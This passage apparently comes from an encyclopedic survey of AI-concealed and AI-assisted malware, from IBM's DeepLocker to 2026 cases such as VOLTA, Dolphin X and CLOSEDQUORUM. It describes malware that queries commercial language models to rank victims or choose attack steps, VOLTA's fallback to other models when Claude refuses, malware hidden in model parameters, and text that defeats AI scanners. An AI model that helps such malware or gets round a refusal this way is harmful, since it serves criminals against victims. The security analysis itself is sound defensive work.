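DeepLocker would undermine that check, because investigators can't read the part that contains the evidence of restraint. Someone who found the carrier application on a million computers might be unable to tell whether the payload would trigger for one general or for every member of an ethnic minority. A state that had built a narrow weapon could not easily prove it without revealing the target.

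Bellovin, Landau and Lin saw a benefit in the same kind of encryption, which Gauss had used. If outsiders can't read a payload, they can't easily copy it for their own attacks. This benefits the public, but it also keeps people from learning what the weapon was for.

SecurityWeek went further and claimed that DeepLocker makes attribution "almost impossible", so states could attack with greater impunity. Hiding the target removes a clue to the attacker's motive, but investigators still have the delivery method, the servers and the rest of the code. Kaspersky linked ShadowHammer to BARIUM, a hacking group that Microsoft had identified in court documents, and judged Gauss to be state-sponsored without unlocking its payload.

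## How security researchers reacted and what has been found since

When IBM presented DeepLocker, parts of the security press treated it as an imminent threat, while a few specialists saw no cause for alarm. As of 6 December 2026, more than eight years later, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a real attack in which a neural network recognized the victim and unlocked the payload. Attackers now put AI inside malware, but for other purposes.

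### Reactions in 2018

Much of the early coverage passed on IBM's warning without testing it. Pierluigi Paganini's *DeepLocker – AI-powered malware are already among us* (2018) appeared on the day of the talk. Despite its title, it describes only IBM's demonstration, largely in IBM's own words. Four days later the antivirus company Bitdefender published Filip Truță's *DeepLocker* (2018), which described an "all-new breed of malware". SecurityWeek added that if the payload were a wiper, which is malware that destroys data, it could ruin the target's computer and erase the evidence of the attack. IBM had not demonstrated this.

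In the same SecurityWeek article, Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, agreed that criminals were already using machine learning to work more efficiently. But he expected AI to produce at most new variations on known attacks, which existing defences could "reliably" stop. He said security companies were also using machine learning successfully, and he saw "absolutely no reason for panic today".

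IBM argued only that DeepLocker could hide a known payload and its target, not that it could invent new ways to hack, so Kolochenko was partly answering a claim IBM hadn't made. His confidence in existing defences is reasonable for tools that watch what a program does once its payload runs. It's harder to justify for antivirus scanners, since nearly all the engines in the later test by Ji and colleagues missed malware disguised this way.

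G DATA subtitled its comment "Interesting, but not yet a threat", but it agreed with IBM that neural networks hide a program's logic from analysts, who would need new techniques. ADMIN magazine's *DeepLocker* quotes IBM's argument that the industry can't wait for real attacks before it starts preparing. G DATA could have accepted that too, since the two companies differed mainly over how soon the attacks would come.

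### DeepLocker in academic papers

Academic authors soon began using DeepLocker as their standard example of AI inside malware. *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) ranks it among the most recent and advanced cases. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* and Ji and colleagues also use it as their example. *MalModel* (2024), a paper on hiding malicious payloads in the AI models of mobile apps, still begins its review of AI-assisted malware with DeepLocker.

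Later papers sometimes stated IBM's claims more strongly than IBM had. IBM called the trigger "almost impossible" to reverse engineer. *Blackbox Trojanising of Deep Learning Models* (2020) says standard reverse engineering is "not possible" because neural networks are black boxes. Readers who see the claim in several papers may mistake it for an established finding, even though each paper cites the same demonstration.

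DeepLocker uses a neural network to recognize its target, but researchers have also tried using one to recognize the attacker. *MalModel* describes DeepC2, an experimental botnet whose hijacked computers search a social network for their operator's account. They use a neural network to compare profile pictures until they find the operator's.

*EvilModel* (2021) is easier to confuse with DeepLocker, because it also combines malware with a neural network. It hides malware in the network's parameters, the numbers (often many millions) that training adjusts. Small changes to these numbers hardly affect the network's answers, so they can be used to store other data. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of hidden malware, cites an experiment in which researchers put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte image-recognition model. The model lost about 1 percent in accuracy.

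In EvilModel, the network only stores the malware. It doesn't choose a victim, and another program has to extract the malware and run it. DeepLocker's network supplies the key to a payload stored elsewhere. Attackers could combine the two ideas, as in StegoNet, which the survey also describes. StegoNet hides malware in a network's parameters and uses the network's output as the trigger.

The two methods also call for different defences. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a new way to hide data in a model and a countermeasure. In tests, the countermeasure made payloads hidden by existing methods unrecoverable, removed those hidden by the new one, and barely reduced the models' performance. A company could in principle apply the countermeasure to every model it downloads, without knowing which ones contain malware. It might not stop DeepLocker, though,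 because a cleaned model that still recognized the victim could produce the key.

### The first AI-embedded malware in real attacks

Stoecklin had expected attackers to use something like DeepLocker by 2020 or 2021. According to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026), the earliest known sample of AI-integrated malware is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. That was about four years later than Stoecklin had expected, and LAMEHUG used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rather than a recognizer.

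In November 2025 Google reported at least five malware families that used AI to rewrite themselves and hide from defenders (Geller, *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, 2025). Google considered two of the strains "pretty nascent", according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). One of them, PromptSteal, relied on an open-source model. Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence group told Axios that Google could build safeguards into its own model, Gemini, but worried that hackers might weaken those safeguards in models they download.

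It can be hard to tell an attack from an experiment. The security company ESET at first took the AI-powered ransomware PromptLock for an active threat, but researchers at New York University had built it as a proof of concept (NYU Tandon, *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*). Recorded Future, itself a security company, complains in *AI Malware* that security vendors rush to present narrow demonstrations or minor incidents as the first AI attack of some kind. It judges that most AI malware activity is still at an early stage and relies heavily on people and ordinary tools.

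### How much AI malware reaches anyone?

The most detailed count comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In August 2026 it published a study of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 of them, or 3 percent, had appeared on customers' computers running the company's protection software. Unit 42 concluded that the rest existed only in sandboxes, in research collections and on VirusTotal, the file-scanning service.

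Many of the 97 percent were not meant to harm anyone. The largest group was research code, including ransomware that demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect it. Companies had submitted other samples to test their defences. A third group was ordinary malware that used the name of a popular AI product, and Unit 42 accepts that these files threaten people who download them.

Unit 42 found that AI did not help the 12 malware samples evade detection. The company's software raised an alert for all of them, using the same methods that catch other malware. Most of the samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably wrote part of the code with AI. The others included a fake recipe app and a file that Unit 42 counted because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. By Unit 42's descriptions, none of the 12 carried or called an AI model while it ran. AI changed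 how people wrote or advertised this malware, so the result has little bearing on malware that uses AI to hide its payload.

The study came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending just before Ukraine reported LAMEHUG. The study therefore could not count infections by any of the AI-embedded malware that researchers made public in the year before publication.

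Unit 42 started with files that somebody had already linked to AI, then checked whether its customers had encountered them, so its count would have missed a DeepLocker-style program that everyone took for a normal video-conferencing application. Files that were absent from these customers' computers may also have reached other people's. Palo Alto Networks sells the software that blocked the samples, so it has an interest in the finding that existing defences work. However, a security company could equally profit from exaggerating the threat, and Unit 42 did the opposite.

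Unit 42 also looked for signs of targeting and found none. The infections were spread across three countries and several industries, which it considers typical of attackers who take whatever victims they can get. Twelve samples are too few to establish whether AI was making malware more precisely targeted, but they provide no evidence that it was.

### AI that ranks victims after infection

In 2026 researchers described two infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, browser data and other valuable information from the computers they infect. Both use AI, or are claimed to, when picking out victims.

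Varonis, a data security company, found Dolphin X for sale on a cybercrime forum. According to its report, *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026), the malware has an "AI Profiler" that scores the people whose computers it has infected, based on the programs they use, the websites they visit and the software they have installed. The criminal gets a daily summary with the most valuable machines at the top.

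Varonis obtained the control panel that buyers of Dolphin X use and studied its network traffic in a laboratory. It did not examine the malware running on an infected computer, so much of its account describes what the seller advertises or the panel offers. UT Austin's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026) points out that nobody has published a count of infections or confirmed a single victim. Nobody has established that AI does the scoring either. A few fixed rules, such as adding points for a password manager, could produce the same kind of list.

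A criminal with data from tens of thousands of computers can't read it all, so data stolen from a university laptop might go unnoticed. If the ranking works, many victims lose this protection, which they didn't know they had. UT Austin warns that a ranking could put researchers' laptops first, since they often hold keys to cloud accounts and computing clusters.

The second program, VOLTA, definitely calls an AI model. In *Appraisal by AI*, a study for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) found that VOLTA first steals passwords, payment cards, cryptocurrency wallets and much else. It then assembles a file on the victim, which can include a home address, an employer and a likely year of birth, and searches the victim's Gmail for receipts that confirm the address. By default it sends this file to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with instructions to rank the victim's assets by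 how easily a criminal could turn them into money.

If Claude refuses, VOLTA tries two other companies' models in turn. Fetterman infers that VOLTA's author expected refusals, but the design doesn't show how often any of the models complied. The AI stage is optional, and VOLTA can steal everything without it. Dutta (2026), citing WIRED, reports in *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* that Talos did not track whether anyone had used VOLTA in real attacks.

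Dolphin X and VOLTA infect broadly and sort their victims afterwards. VOLTA takes people's passwords before ranking them, so even those it ranks low have already lost theirs. DeepLocker would select its targets before the payload ran, so the people it rejected would keep their files. Dolphin X and VOLTA are closer to the CCleaner attack, in which the attackers also profiled everyone before sorting them. AI could let attackers sort a very large number of victims with little effort.

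These programs don't use a recognizer to conceal a target either. VOLTA's instructions to the AI model are in plain English, so Talos's analysts could read exactly what its operator wanted to know. An analyst with a copy of DeepLocker would not find a description of the victim in it.

### CLOSEDQUORUM

In September 2026 Talos published its analysis of CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that uses language models to direct the attack itself. Markovic explains that once the malware is on a computer, it prompts four commercial models to choose its next step from a fixed menu. The options include stealing data and keeping the malware on the machine. The malware follows the option with the most votes and breaks ties using a set order of preference among the models.

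CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't need a server to send it commands, so defenders have no such server to find and block. It fits IBM's talk of autonomous, adaptive attacks better than DeepLocker does, although it can only choose from a menu of actions. The models choose what the malware does to a computer it has already infected, but not whose computer it attacks.

### Could DeepLocker-like malware be in use unnoticed?

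Some current searches for AI malware would probably miss a program like DeepLocker, because a face recognizer built into the malware needs neither prompts for a language model nor the internet address of an AI provider. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA with CAIRN, a tool that searches information about files for traces of AI such as these.

Malware can still be found when its payload is locked. Kaspersky found Gauss without being able to decrypt its payload, and found ShadowHammer although it stayed inactive on most of the computers it reached. Suppose, for illustration, that each DeepLocker-style campaign since 2018 had an independent one in five chance of being discovered by now. A single campaign would probably still be secret, but the chance that 20 campaigns had all stayed secret would be 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. The lack of any confirmed case is therefore much stronger evidence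 against widespread use than against one or two attacks by a capable intelligence agency.

Attackers can also be quick to copy a trick they find useful. Talos traced one, text that stops AI-based scanners from analyzing a file properly, to an instructor who teaches people to test defences by attacking them. It turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack. Criminals have not visibly copied DeepLocker's basic idea in the more than eight years it has been public, which suggests that few have found it worth the trouble.

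One reason may be that simpler triggers still work. TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* (2026) describes SLEEPWALKER, which poses as part of ESET's security software and can stay idle for weeks until it receives a specially crafted network signal. Defenders can look for that signal, a weakness DeepLocker would avoid. But an operator who already knows which computer to attack can send the signal at the right moment, so the malware doesn't have to recognize anyone.
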